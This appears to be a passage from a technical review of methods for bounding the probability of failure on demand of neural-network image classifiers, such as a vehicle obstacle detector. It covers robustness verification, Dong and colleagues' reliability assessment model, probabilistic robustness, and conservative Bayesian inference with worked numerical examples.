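Robustness verification does little to tighten a bound from test results, but it might bound the pfd by itself. It proves that the detector gives the same output for every image in a neighbourhood of a known image. If that output is correct throughout the neighbourhood, the detector cannot fail there. Enough such neighbourhoods might cover nearly every image the vehicle will encounter, and the probability of encountering an image outside them would then be an upper bound on the pfd.

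### Covering a line

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the idea with inputs that lie on a line. Each known input sits in the middle of a verified interval, on which the network always gives the same correct answer. Suppose that the intervals cover all but a fraction ε of the line and that every point is equally likely to come up. The next input then falls outside the intervals with probability ε. The network may or may not fail there, but it cannot fail anywhere else, so its pfd is at most ε. (The paper's text calls this a lower bound, but its formula gives an upper one.)

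If all inputs are equally likely, the intervals must cover 99.99% of the line to support a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.0001. If some inputs are more common than others, coverage must be weighted by the operational profile instead of measured by length. For example, if 1% of inputs fall in a gap that makes up 0.01% of the line, the bound on the pfd is 0.01.

The argument also holds only if the true label is the same throughout each neighbourhood, which a verifier cannot check. A distant pedestrian in grey clothes on a grey road may change each pixel only slightly. A neighbourhood around the empty road could then include images with the pedestrian, and the verifier would certify that the detector outputs "clear" for all of them. The verifier may also have bugs, and the profile may be wrong. Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor to express such doubts as a number. An assessor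 with confidence θ that the assumptions hold has confidence θ that the pfd is at most ε, and can use this as a prior when operating data arrive.

### Why the argument fails for images

Researchers often measure the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. The neighbourhood of radius 0.3 around an image spans at most 0.6 of each pixel's range, so it fills at most 0.6⁷⁸⁴, or about 1 part in 10¹⁷⁴, of the space of possible images. The neighbourhoods around all 70,000 MNIST images together fill less than 1 part in 10¹⁶⁹.

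Measuring coverage by volume exaggerates the problem, because nearly all of that space is random static that no camera would produce. But coverage of the operational profile is hardly better. A new image lies in a verified neighbourhood only if each of its pixels is within 0.3 of the same pixel in one known image, and moving a pen stroke slightly to the left breaks that condition. For camera images, ε would be close to 1, and the bound would show only that the pfd is at most about 100%.

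Even a single neighbourhood can be too hard to verify. Dong and colleagues ran the verifier AI2 on neighbourhoods in MNIST and CIFAR-10, using two networks for each dataset, and it verified none of the four cases. In one MNIST case, a sampling method estimated that only about 6 in 10¹⁹ of the images in the neighbourhood were misclassified. The verifier gave no guarantee for a region where random noise would practically never cause a failure. An assessment can still use such regions if it estimates the share of failing images in each one instead of requiring proof that there are none.

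### The reliability assessment model

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) introduced a method based on such estimates, and Dong and colleagues extended it to images. The method divides the input space into m small cells that do not overlap and leave no gaps. If Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell, then

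$$\text{pfd} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} Op_i\,\lambda_i$$

This is the formula for generalisation error with the inputs grouped by cell. Setting λᵢ to 0 in the verified cells and to 1 in all others gives the bound from the line example.

Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on a challenge from the rail company Siemens Mobility, in which a network sorts points in a unit square into two classes.

The first step is to choose cells small enough for all the points in a cell to share one true label. This relies on earlier research, which found that images with different labels lie well apart in real image datasets. The separation in the Siemens data was estimated at 0.004013, so each cell is 0.004 wide, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. Such an estimate tends to be too high, because more data can only reduce the smallest distance found between points with different labels.

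Next they estimate the operational profile by kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each collected data point and adds up the bumps. Opᵢ is the height of the summed bumps at a cell's centre multiplied by the cell's area. To measure the uncertainty, they repeat the fit on random resamples of the data and measure how much the height varies. The data need no labels but must represent the intended use, and balanced training data often do not. Dong and colleagues suggest reweighting such data, adding simulated or historical data, or updating the estimate during operation. All of these leave rare scenes poorly measured. Ten thousand images would contain, on average, one example of a scene with probability 0.0001, so the width of the bump largely determines the estimate for such a scene.

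Dong and colleagues find λᵢ by drawing random points from the cell, running the network on them and counting the wrong answers. They treat all points in a cell as equally likely. If the cell contains labelled data, they use its label as the true label for the whole cell, and if the labels conflict, they set λᵢ to 1 to be cautious. If the cell is empty, they use the majority vote of the network's own answers there. If the network is wrong throughout an empty cell, the majority vote gives the wrong label and they record no failures. They accept that this is a strong assumption where a network has regions of very poor performance, and suggest paying people to label samples there.

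Finally, they multiply the two estimates for each cell and add up the products. Writing E for an estimate and V for its variance, and treating all the estimates as independent, they calculate the variance of the total as

$$V[\text{pfd}] = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big( E[\lambda_i]^2\,V[Op_i] + E[Op_i]^2\,V[\lambda_i] + V[\lambda_i]\,V[Op_i] \Big)$$

The upper bound is the estimated pfd plus a multiple of the square root of this variance. The normal distribution gives a multiple of 1.645 for 95% confidence and 1.96 for 97.5%.

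### An example with three cells

Suppose the obstacle detector's input space had only three cells, and the testers ran a million random inputs from each. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Cell | Probability of the cell | Share of the cell that fails | Contribution to the pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 ± 0.01 | 0.00001 ± 0.000003 | 0.000009 |
| B | 0.09 ± 0.01 | 0.0002 ± 0.000014 | 0.000018 |
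| C | 0.01 ± 0.002 | 0.005 ± 0.00007 | 0.00005 |

The estimated pfd is 0.000077. The variance formula gives a standard deviation of 0.000011, so the 95% upper bound is 0.000095, just below the limit of 0.0001.

Cell C receives 1% of the demands but contributes two-thirds of the pfd. Uncertainty about how often C occurs accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the variance, and running the network on more inputs from C would not reduce that uncertainty. If C's true probability were 0.02 instead of 0.01, and A's were 0.01 lower, the pfd would be 0.000127 and would exceed the detector's target.

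The bound also depends on the independence assumption. If the errors in all three cells rose and fell together, the standard deviation would be 0.000015 and the bound 0.000102, slightly over the limit.

### Results on synthetic data

Dong and colleagues applied the full method to the Siemens data and to two other sets of points on a square, one sparse and one dense.

| Dataset | Test error | Estimated pfd | 97.5% upper bound |
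|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

All three upper bounds are below the test error, by a factor of nearly ten for the sparse data. Dong and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the networks' robustness. But if the test points come from the operational profile, the test error estimates the same pfd, and a valid upper bound should rarely fall so far below it. Small test sets could explain part of the difference, but a more likely cause is the vote in empty cells, which hides failures wherever the network is consistently wrong. The gap is widest for the sparse data, which should have the most empty cells, and narrowest for the dense data.

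The bounds are also implausibly close to the estimates. For the Siemens data, each bump in the density estimate had a width parameter of 0.2, fifty times the width of a cell. One data point therefore affects thousands of cells, so the errors in those cells cannot be independent. The variances the paper reports match its bounds only if they are actually standard deviations. Treating them as variances would raise the Siemens bound to 0.88%, still less than half the test error.

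### Extending the method to images

A grid of cells is impossible for images, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues instead train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. They used 8 numbers for an MNIST digit and 16 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. They estimate the profile in this compressed space, rebuild an image from each compressed point, and treat the neighbourhood around the rebuilt image as a cell. As they cannot examine every neighbourhood, they pick k of them at random and calculate

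$$\text{pfd} \approx \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

where wᵢ is the estimated probability of neighbourhood i.

Failures within a neighbourhood can be too rare to find by plain random sampling, so Dong and colleagues use adaptive multilevel splitting, which Webb and colleagues had applied to neural networks. The method tracks how close each noisy image comes to causing a failure. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) defines this margin as the network's highest score for any wrong class minus its score for the right one, so a margin of zero or more means a failure. The method keeps the tenth of the noisy images with the highest margins, generates new ones that at least match the lowest margin kept, and repeats until that lowest margin reaches zero. Each round multiplies the probability by about a tenth, so it takes around 18 rounds to reach the figure of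 6 in 10¹⁹. At that probability, plain sampling would need more than 10¹⁸ images on average to find one failure.

Extending the method to images introduces further errors. The rebuilt images keep the main object but blur the background, which for a vehicle may include a distant pedestrian. The variance now reflects only the random choice of neighbourhoods, not any error in the profile or in the failing shares.

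The weights also appear to count the profile twice. Under the model's assumptions, the collected images come from the profile, so common scenes already supply most of the neighbourhoods, and the formula then gives each of those neighbourhoods a larger weight as well. Suppose 90% of images show easy scenes on which the detector never fails, and 10% show hard scenes on which it fails 1% of the time. The true pfd is 0.1%. In a sample of 1,000 such images, if each easy image has nine times the weight of a hard one, the hard images receive only 1.2% of the total weight (100 of 8,200). The estimate is then 0.012%, about an eighth of the true value, whereas a plain average would be correct. Dong and colleagues do list the way they build this sample as a source of bias.

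### Results on images and vehicles

For each image dataset, Dong and colleagues compared a normally trained network with one trained on images altered to fool it (adversarial training).

| Dataset and training | Test error | Estimated pfd |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 16.28% | 9.7% |

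The lowest estimate, 0.018%, is less than twice the obstacle detector's limit, but the same network misclassified more than 2% of ordinary test images. For the normally trained MNIST network, the unweighted average over the neighbourhoods was above the test error, while the weighted estimate was about 50 times lower than the test error. Counting the profile twice would lower the weighted estimate in this way if the common digits are also easy to classify.

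On CIFAR-10, the two measures rank the networks differently. Adversarial training nearly doubled the test error but cut the estimated pfd by two-thirds. The estimate assumes that every pixel receives independent random noise of up to 0.1, and the normally trained network performs poorly under that noise. To justify choosing the adversarially trained network, a safety case would need evidence that the camera produces such noise.

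Dong and colleagues also tried the method on two vehicles, both using the object detector YOLOv3. One was a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects in a tank, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage. The autoencoder reduced each image from 196,608 numbers to 8, and the neighbourhoods had a radius of 0.06. Adversarial training improved the estimated pfd but lowered the network's mean average precision on test images from 0.92 to 0.85. Mean average precision is a score from 0 to 1 for how well detections match the labelled objects.

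The other was a physical ground vehicle, a Jackal robot that had to recognise five traffic signs. Adversarial training reduced its precision from 0.99 to 0.80, and its precision on one-way signs from 0.99 to 0.52. Dong and colleagues concluded that a loss this large could outweigh the gain in robustness and make the network less reliable. Their pfd estimates for both vehicles settled as they sampled more neighbourhoods. This shows that the sampling error is small, but more samples would not remove errors in the profile or the labels.

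The method's results agreed with an estimate from 100,000 plain random samples on a medical model with 11 inputs, which predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients. Such a check is feasible with so few inputs, but it is weak evidence that the method works on images, where most of the difficulty comes from the autoencoder and the choice of neighbourhoods.

### Random noise and worst-case guarantees

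Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a network keeps its output when random noise changes the input. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) surveys 15 papers that estimate it or related measures, nearly all for image classification. Dong and colleagues point out that a classifier that answers "dog" to every image is perfectly robust by this definition without being accurate, so they compare outputs with the true label.

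A worst-case guarantee is much stronger than probabilistic robustness because it rules out any failing image within the set distance, whatever kind of noise is added and even if an attacker chooses the changes. Probabilistic robustness allows some failing images as long as the stated noise rarely produces them. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 trained networks on both measures. One normally trained CIFAR-10 network kept 97.6% of its correct answers under random noise of up to 0.03 per pixel but got every image wrong when an attack algorithm chose the changes.

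Probabilistic robustness suits a pfd claim better, because a pfd of 0.0001 allows for some failures. But Zhang and colleagues count only images that the network classified correctly before noise was added, so their scores leave out its ordinary errors. The normally trained network was 94.9% accurate without noise and kept 97.6% of its correct answers under noise. Multiplying these gives 92.6% correct under noise, or a failure rate of about 7.4%. A network with standard adversarial training had a better robustness score, keeping 99.6% of its correct answers under the same noise, but it was only 83.8% accurate to begin with. Its failure rate was therefore about 16.5%, more than twice that of the normally trained network.

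The type of noise also matters. With a noise limit of 0.12 per pixel, the normally trained network kept 47% of its correct answers under uniform noise and 31% under Gaussian noise.

Because the real noise distribution is rarely known, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, propose searching a permitted set of distributions for the one that gives the lowest robustness. They prove that this lowest figure lies between the worst-case figure and the figure for any single distribution in the set. If the set includes every distribution, the result equals the worst case, because one of them always produces the most damaging change. For a CIFAR-10 network with a noise limit of about 0.06, they measured robustness of 97.2% under uniform noise, 76.3% under the noise their search found, and 0% under attack.

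The 76.3% is still not a safe lower limit. The search that produced it let the noise depend on both the image and its true label. When Wang and colleagues restricted the noise to depend on the label alone, the figure fell to 64.9%. The wider search should have found noise at least as damaging, so it had not reached the minimum. An incomplete search makes a network look more robust than it is.

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, average the probability of a correct answer over both the inputs and the noise, and show that the result is ordinary accuracy on the input distribution blurred by that noise. One minus this average is therefore the probability of failure on demand (pfd) for a vehicle whose images all carry the added noise. Real test images already contain the camera's own noise, so adding more without a reason gives the pfd for a different operational profile.

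Mu and Lim also prove that the share of inputs with a worst-case certificate is a lower bound on this average. To show a pfd of 0.0001 this way, a verifier would have to certify 99.99% of inputs. In Zhang and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 comparison, no network classified more than 49% of test images correctly under the strongest attack. A verifier cannot certify an image on which an attack succeeds, so certificates could not bring the pfd bound for these networks below about 0.51.

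The work now extends to networks that output a quantity instead of a class. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) proposes a measure that suggests a probable upper limit on a network's mean squared error when its inputs are noisy. For a safety case, someone would still have to decide how large an error counts as a failure and estimate how often errors exceed that size.

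### Noisy copies are not new demands

Dong and colleagues describe their method as enlarging the test set with extra cases around each original image. The extra cases need no new labels, but they are not independent demands. Suppose the testers take 300 labelled images from the operational profile and add 1,000 noisy copies of each. They now have about 300,000 results from only 300 scenes. If the detector fails on one scene in 200, which is 50 times its limit of 0.0001, there is a 22% chance that the sample contains no failing scene, and the noisy copies would then probably not reveal the problem. By the rule of three, 300 scenes without a failure support a bound of only 1%. The noisy copies can show that the detector is fragile around scenes it has passed, but a bound of 0.0001 still takes about 30,000 separately drawn and labelled scenes, as many as an ordinary test.

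## Combining development evidence with failure-free operation

After a failure-free test on 30,000 fresh demands, the binomial formula gives the same bound on the detector's pfd however carefully its builders worked. It takes no account of whether they checked every label or had built reliable detectors before. Bayesian inference can include this development evidence in the assessor's prior, and failure-free operation then raises confidence from that starting point. However, it is hard to state a prior that the evidence justifies.

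### Why the prior matters when nothing fails

Write X for the unknown pfd. After n demands without a failure, the assessor's confidence that X is at most b is

$$\Pr(X \le b \mid n \text{ successes}) = \frac{\int_0^{b} (1-x)^n \, dF(x)}{\int_0^{1} (1-x)^n \, dF(x)}$$

F is the prior, and (1 − x)ⁿ is the chance that a detector with pfd x handles n demands without failing. Multiplying the prior by this chance removes nearly all the probability from high pfds and leaves most of it on very low ones.

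Assessors with no particular opinion often use a standard prior. The uniform prior makes every pfd from 0 to 1 equally likely, while the Jeffreys prior puts more probability near the two ends. For 95% confidence in a pfd of 0.0001, an assessor needs about 30,000 failure-free demands with the uniform prior, one fewer than with the frequentist test, and about 19,200 with the Jeffreys prior. The difference of roughly 10,000 demands is due entirely to the shapes of the two priors near zero. Before the test, the detector has a 0.01% chance of meeting its limit under the uniform prior and a 0.64% chance under the Jeffreys prior. An assessor is unlikely to have evidence for either figure.

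The choice of prior matters much less once failures have been observed. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, compared the two priors on a record with 43 failures, and the amounts of operation required under each differed by about 1%.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, argue that the uniform prior is less cautious than its average pfd of 0.5 suggests. A few successes are enough to rule out the very high pfds, and confidence then climbs quickly. Suppose an assessor gives a program a 50% chance of having no faults and spreads the other 50% uniformly over all pfds. After 1,000 successes, the chance of passing the next 1,000 demands is 99.95%. With other priors that give the same 50% chance of no faults, it can be as low as 83%.

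### The worst case over a set of priors

In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, rather than choosing a full prior distribution. Zhao and colleagues, in their framework for neural networks, list the usual forms of these beliefs: a limit on the average pfd, a confidence in some bound, a probability that the pfd is exactly zero, or a minimum chance of passing a given number of tests. Infinitely many priors fit any such belief. CBI applies Bayes' rule to all of them and takes the least favourable result. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) defines this result as the infimum, the greatest lower bound over all priors consistent with the stated beliefs.

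Suppose the assessor states only one belief, that the pfd is at most e with confidence a, and wants to claim a looser bound b. The posterior confidence in b is T/(T + U), where T is the weight remaining at or below b after the n successes and U is the weight remaining above b. In the worst case, T is as small and U as large as is consistent with the stated belief.

- The probability a lies somewhere between 0 and e. The chance of passing n demands is smallest at the upper end, so the weight is smallest when all of this probability sits at e. It then contributes a(1 − e)ⁿ to T.
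- The remaining 1 − a lies above e. Any part of it between e and b would add to T, so the worst case puts all of it above b. There its weight is largest as close to b as possible, which gives U = (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ.

The worst-case confidence in b is therefore

$$\frac{a(1-e)^n}{a(1-e)^n + (1-a)(1-b)^n}$$

This is the zero-failure case of a theorem that Zhao and colleagues proved for records with any number of failures. This case is easier to use when written as odds. The odds that the bound holds start at a/(1 − a), and each success multiplies them by (1 − e)/(1 − b).

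If e = 0.00001 and b = 0.0001 for the obstacle detector, each success multiplies the odds by about 1.00009. An assessor with a = 0.9 starts at odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, which takes about 8,300 demands. An assessor with a = 0.5 starts at even odds and needs about 32,700 demands, which is more than the frequentist test requires without a prior. The two methods require the same number of demands when a is about 0.56.

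The distance between e and b matters as much as a does:

| Prior belief: the pfd is at most | Demands for 95% confidence in 0.0001, if a = 0.9 | If a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,500 | 29,400 |
| 0.00001 | 8,300 | 32,700 |
| 0.00005 | 14,900 | 58,900 |
| 0.00009 | 74,700 | 294,400 |
| 0.0001 | never | never |

In the last row, e equals b. In the worst case, the pfd equals the bound with probability a and is otherwise just above it. Detectors with those two pfds pass any test almost equally often, so an assessor cannot distinguish them by any number of successes, and the confidence stays at a. An assessor who says only "I am 80% confident that the pfd is at most 0.0001" will still be 80% confident after a billion successes. For a bound tighter than e, the worst-case confidence is zero because the stated belief puts no probability there.

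So the development evidence has to support a stronger claim than the safety case needs, though with less confidence. Having 90% confidence in a bound ten times tighter cuts the required testing by a factor of 3.6, and this factor is almost the same for any small b. If a demand is a whole encounter with an obstacle and the vehicle has twenty encounters an hour, the required driving falls from about 1,500 hours to 415. If a demand is a labelled image, the saving is about 21,700 labels, and justifying the prior could easily take more work than labelling those images.

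### What one failure does

A single failure can reduce confidence in the bound from 95% to zero. The belief that the pfd is at most e, held with probability a, allows the pfd to be exactly zero, and in the worst case all of that probability is at zero. After k failures in n demands, each possible pfd x is weighted by xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which is zero at x = 0 if k ≥ 1. One failure therefore eliminates the probability at zero and leaves only pfds above b, so no later run of successes can restore confidence in the bound.

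Even a detector as good as the assessor hoped, with a true pfd of 0.00001, has an 8% chance of at least one failure in 8,300 demands.

The solution is to justify a lower limit l on the pfd, so that the probability a cannot be placed at a pfd of zero. Suppose l is one in a million. If the detector passes 8,302 demands and fails the next, the worst-case confidence drops to 17% and returns to 95% after about 54,000 demands in total. The binomial test needs about 47,000 with one failure, so the favourable prior now increases the testing required. Each tenfold reduction in l adds roughly 23,000 demands, so, oddly, an assessor who thinks the pfd might be below one in a million has to ask for more testing.

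For a whole vehicle, an assessor can base the lower limit on hardware such as tyres. For a classifier, Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, suggest using errors that have never been eliminated from comparable systems. They cite a comparison of 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets, in which detection errors persisted. They also suggest using estimates of the Bayes error, the error that no classifier could avoid. Neither kind of evidence proves a physical limit, and Salako and Muhammad advise an assessor who cannot rule out lower values to reduce the limit, to zero if necessary. If the record separates false alarms from misses, a limit on their total is not enough.

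Strigini and Povyakalo defend the collapse. They argue that when a product reputed to have no design faults fails, a normal reaction is to withdraw it and look for the fault, and the old safety argument no longer holds. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, add that a result of zero is no more pessimistic than the assessor's own statements permit. The collapse is reasonable for a simple shutdown system. But few people expect an image classifier never to fail, so for a network the collapse mostly shows that the stated belief left out something the assessor knew.

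### The chance of passing the next demands

A statement such as "95% confident that the pfd is at most 0.0001" is hard to use in a larger calculation because it leaves open how to treat the other 5%. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes how this problem arose in the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The software of the reactor's main protection system was supposed to have a pfd no worse than 0.0001, but experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the whole plant found that 0.001 would be enough. At one stage, people seemed to reason that because they were reasonably confident of 0.0001, they could treat 0.001 as the true value.

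Bishop and colleagues asked when such reasoning is valid. They worked with the probability of failure on the next demand, which is the pfd averaged over the assessor's beliefs. Suppose the assessor has confidence a that a detector's pfd is at most e, and there is no operating record. In the worst case, the pfd is e if the bound holds and 1 if it doesn't, so the average is (1 − a) + ae. To justify using 0.001 as the probability of failure on the next demand, an assessor who believes the pfd is at most 0.0001 would need to be 99.91% confident in that belief.

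A short record of failure-free operation helps a great deal, because a single success rules out a pfd of 1. In one example, the assessor is 99% confident that the pfd is at most 0.0005. The worst-case chance of failure on the next demand is 0.0105 before operation, 0.00057 after 50 successes and 0.000504 after 1,000, and it never falls below 0.0005.

For the obstacle detector, with a = 0.9 and e = 0.00001, the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand falls to 0.0001 after about 440 successes, whereas 95% confidence that the pfd is no more than 0.0001 takes 8,300. But the worst-case figure is an average over a 96% chance that the pfd is 0.00001 and a 4% chance that it is about 0.0024, which is 24 times the limit. A regulator who cares about that 4% should ask for the 95% confidence bound.

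An operator may care more about the chance of completing the next m demands without failure. Bishop and colleagues warn against calculating it from the worst-case figure for one demand. After those 440 successes, raising 0.9999 to the power 1,000 gives a 90% chance of passing the next 1,000 demands, although the true worst case is 95%. This shortcut is too pessimistic, but reusing a worst-case prior can be too optimistic. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in 0.0001 puts the doubtful 10% just above that bound. Using it to calculate the chance of failure on the next demand after the same 440 successes gives 0.000019, less than a fifth of the true worst case. Zhao, Salako and colleagues give similar examples, all of which err towards optimism.

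Strigini and Povyakalo solved the problem of the next m demands for an assessor who states only a probability P that the software has no faults. They proved that the worst prior puts the remaining 1 − P at a single pfd, q. After n successes, the chance of passing m more demands is

$$\frac{P + (1-P)(1-q)^{n+m}}{P + (1-P)(1-q)^{n}}$$

The most damaging value of q is an intermediate one, high enough to cause a failure in the next m demands but low enough for the system to have survived the first n. When m equals n and P is 0.5, the minimum probability of no failure in the next m demands is 83%, whatever n is. With P at 0.9 it is 97%. If the assessor looks ten times as far ahead as the record extends, the minimum for P = 0.5 drops to 60%, and for longer horizons it approaches P.

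Salako and Muhammad (2025) give the general solution. Their assessor divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and states a probability for each. They show that one point in each interval is enough to represent the worst case, so a search over infinitely many curves becomes a search for a few positions. With no failures, the positions depend on a critical pfd y*. Intervals below y* have their probability at their upper ends, intervals above it have theirs at their lower ends, and the interval that contains y* has it at y*. The worst-case chance of passing the next m demands after n successes is then

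$$\frac{m+n}{n}\,(1-y^{*})^{m}$$

with y* chosen so that this equals the chance calculated from the positions themselves. After a failure, a lower critical value also appears, from which nearby probability moves away. The lowest interval then counts for nothing, because its probability sits at zero. The assessor needs at least three intervals, or the answer is always zero.

They also measured how much a fully specified prior reduces the testing required. To claim a 99% chance of passing the next 46 demands, an assessor with a uniform prior needs 4,602 successes. They then kept only the probabilities which that prior gives to pfds below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. With only those three probabilities, the assessor needs 46,861 successes. The difference of about 42,000 comes entirely from the shape of the prior within the intervals.

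### Possible perfection

A probability that the pfd is exactly zero is valuable because it gives the same assurance however many demands the system faces. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a system that must be 99% likely to get through its whole life without a failure. Its pfd must be about 0.0001 if it will face 100 demands, and about 0.000001 if it will face 10,000. A 99% probability of perfection would meet the requirement for any number of demands.

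It also helps when a simple second system backs up the complex one. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues use Littlewood and Rushby's result that the pair's pfd is at most the complex system's pfd multiplied by the probability that the simple one is imperfect. If the detector's pfd were 0.001 and a simple emergency-stop monitor had a 5% chance of being imperfect, the pair's pfd would be at most 0.00005. The two need not fail independently, because the calculation already assumes that an imperfect monitor fails whenever the detector does.

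A claim that a system is perfect can be easier to believe than a claim that it has a very low failure rate. A reviewer might accept that a small program with a simple job, checked by formal proof, has a good chance of being entirely correct. Bishop and colleagues contrast this with someone who says a system is too complex to be correct, but who is still reasonably confident that its pfd is extremely small. An image classifier seems closer to the complex system than to the small program.

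Zhao and colleagues nevertheless extend the idea to networks in their framework, by splitting generalisation error into three parts:

$$G = \underbrace{(G - G_{\text{best}})}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{(G_{\text{best}} - G_{\text{Bayes}})}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{G_{\text{Bayes}}}_{\text{Bayes error}}$$

G_best is the lowest error that any network of the chosen architecture could achieve, and G_Bayes is the lowest that any classifier could achieve. If the detector's error were 0.0005, G_best were 0.0002 and G_Bayes were 0.00005, the estimation error would be 0.0003 and the approximation error 0.00015. Training reduces the estimation error, and the choice of architecture reduces the approximation error. The Bayes error depends on the task and the data. Zhao and colleagues see the aim of development as reducing the estimation and approximation errors to zero.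 A network that achieved this would be "possibly perfect", and an assessor might have some prior confidence that the network had achieved it.

For support, they cite research on whether training can find the globally best network, meaning the one with the lowest loss on the training images. But estimation error concerns images from the operational profile. A network can fit its training images almost perfectly and still have a large estimation error, like the networks that Göring and colleagues pushed to memorise their training set.

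A less extreme case would also exceed the detector's limit. Suppose its roads contain 1,000 kinds of unusual scene, each with a probability of one in a million. A training set of 100,000 images would include about 95 of these kinds and miss about 905. If the network learned every training image but failed on every kind of scene missing from the training set, its training error would be zero and its pfd about 0.0009, nine times the limit.

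Noisy labels weaken the inference further. If the labels have an irreducible error of 1 in 1,000, the best possible classifier will disagree with about 100 of the 100,000 training labels. A network that agrees with all of them has also learned the labellers' mistakes, so zero training error is evidence against the claim that training found the best network.

### What irreducible error does to a claim of perfection

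If the estimation and approximation errors were both zero, the pfd would still equal the Bayes error. With a Bayes error of 0.001, such a detector would be wrong once in every 1,000 demands on average and would almost certainly fail at least once in a test of 30,000 demands.

Part of this error depends on what counts as a failure. If two careful people disagree about how to classify a plastic bag, the safety case can count either answer as correct, and those images stop contributing to the pfd. Another part comes from the camera. A pedestrian obscured by glare can produce the same pixels as an empty road, so any classifier that gives one answer for that image will sometimes be wrong. Redefining failure to exclude these errors would only hide a real danger.

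The assessor can claim that the pfd may be very close to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo call this "quasi-fault-freeness" and show that their method still works if the favourable probability is assigned to a small positive pfd. The claim then supports failure-free operation over only a limited number of demands. If the irreducible pfd is 0.00001, even the ideal detector has only a 90% chance of handling 10,000 demands without failure, and a 37% chance for 100,000. However, a well-supported figure for the irreducible error also provides the lower limit on the pfd that keeps confidence above zero after a failure.

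### Where the starting belief could come from

The useful belief in the detector example was 90% confidence that the pfd is at most 0.00001. Reaching that confidence by testing alone would take about 230,000 demands without a failure, and the claim of 0.0001 would then need no further support. CBI can therefore reduce the testing needed only if the prior belief rests on evidence other than counted demands. The assessor must not count a test result again after using it to set the prior.

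Formal verification and learning theory cannot support this belief today, because the bounds they give are far above 0.0001. If e is above the claimed bound, the formula gives zero confidence in the claim, even if the assessor is almost certain that the error is at most e.

The record of earlier products is a more natural source. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues interpret the probability of perfection as the share of perfect programs among all those that a given development process could produce for a given kind of problem. An assessor can learn about this share from earlier products of the same process, although long operation without failure doesn't prove that a product was perfect. With neural networks, a team can generate such a population by retraining from different random starting points. But those networks are trained on the same images, so any gaps in the images are likely to affect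 all of them. Earlier projects with their own data would be better evidence.

The amount of history needed is large. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of a process's detectors have a pfd of 0.00001 or less, a company would need 29 earlier detectors that all met the bound. Showing that each detector met it, again at 95% confidence, takes about 300,000 demands without a failure, or 8.7 million for all 29. A company might already have this evidence from products in service, but it would not collect that much just to save 21,700 demands on the next detector.

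Most assessors would therefore rely on expert judgement. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees few products and rarely learns their true pfd. Bishop and colleagues add that experts are especially poor at estimating the extreme tails of a distribution, which is where a pfd of 0.00001 lies.

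Formal elicitation can make these judgements more consistent. Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe protocols in which experts review the evidence and say how surprised they would be by various patterns of success and failure. NUREG-1150, a large US nuclear risk study, used formal elicitation for quantities with too little experimental data. No prior is objectively correct, so the aim is a transparent judgement that others can reproduce. When several values of a are defensible, Salako and Muhammad recommend checking how much the conclusion depends on the choice.

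In the detector example, the number of failure-free demands the assessor needs depends heavily on a, the prior confidence in a pfd of 0.00001. The assessor needs about 17,300 demands with a = 0.8 and 8,300 with a = 0.9. With a = 0.95 none are needed, because the belief already meets the target. Few experts could explain why they were 95% rather than 90% confident in such a pfd. Using the lowest defensible value of a is safe, since the worst-case confidence always rises with a, but if that value is below 56%, the ordinary test needs fewer demands.

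Littlewood, Strigini and Rushby proposed using experiments to test the theory that predicts failure-free operation from confidence that software has no faults. They describe this as difficult because critical software should be so good that neither late checks nor operation reveal any faults, which leaves little to measure.

### Conservative relative to what

Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress that the conservatism of a CBI result is "relative, not absolute". No prior consistent with the stated beliefs gives a lower answer for the same claim, statistical model and data. An error in any of these can make the result too optimistic.

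The argument is most vulnerable to an error in the stated belief, a. Suppose the assessor uses a = 0.9 where the evidence justified only 0.5. After 8,300 successes, the calculation gives 95% confidence, but the evidence supports a worst-case confidence of only 68%. Flawed test results matter less here because the successes raised confidence by only five percentage points, from the assessor's initial 90% to 95%. If wrong labels hid half of the detector's failures, the correct figure would be 93%.

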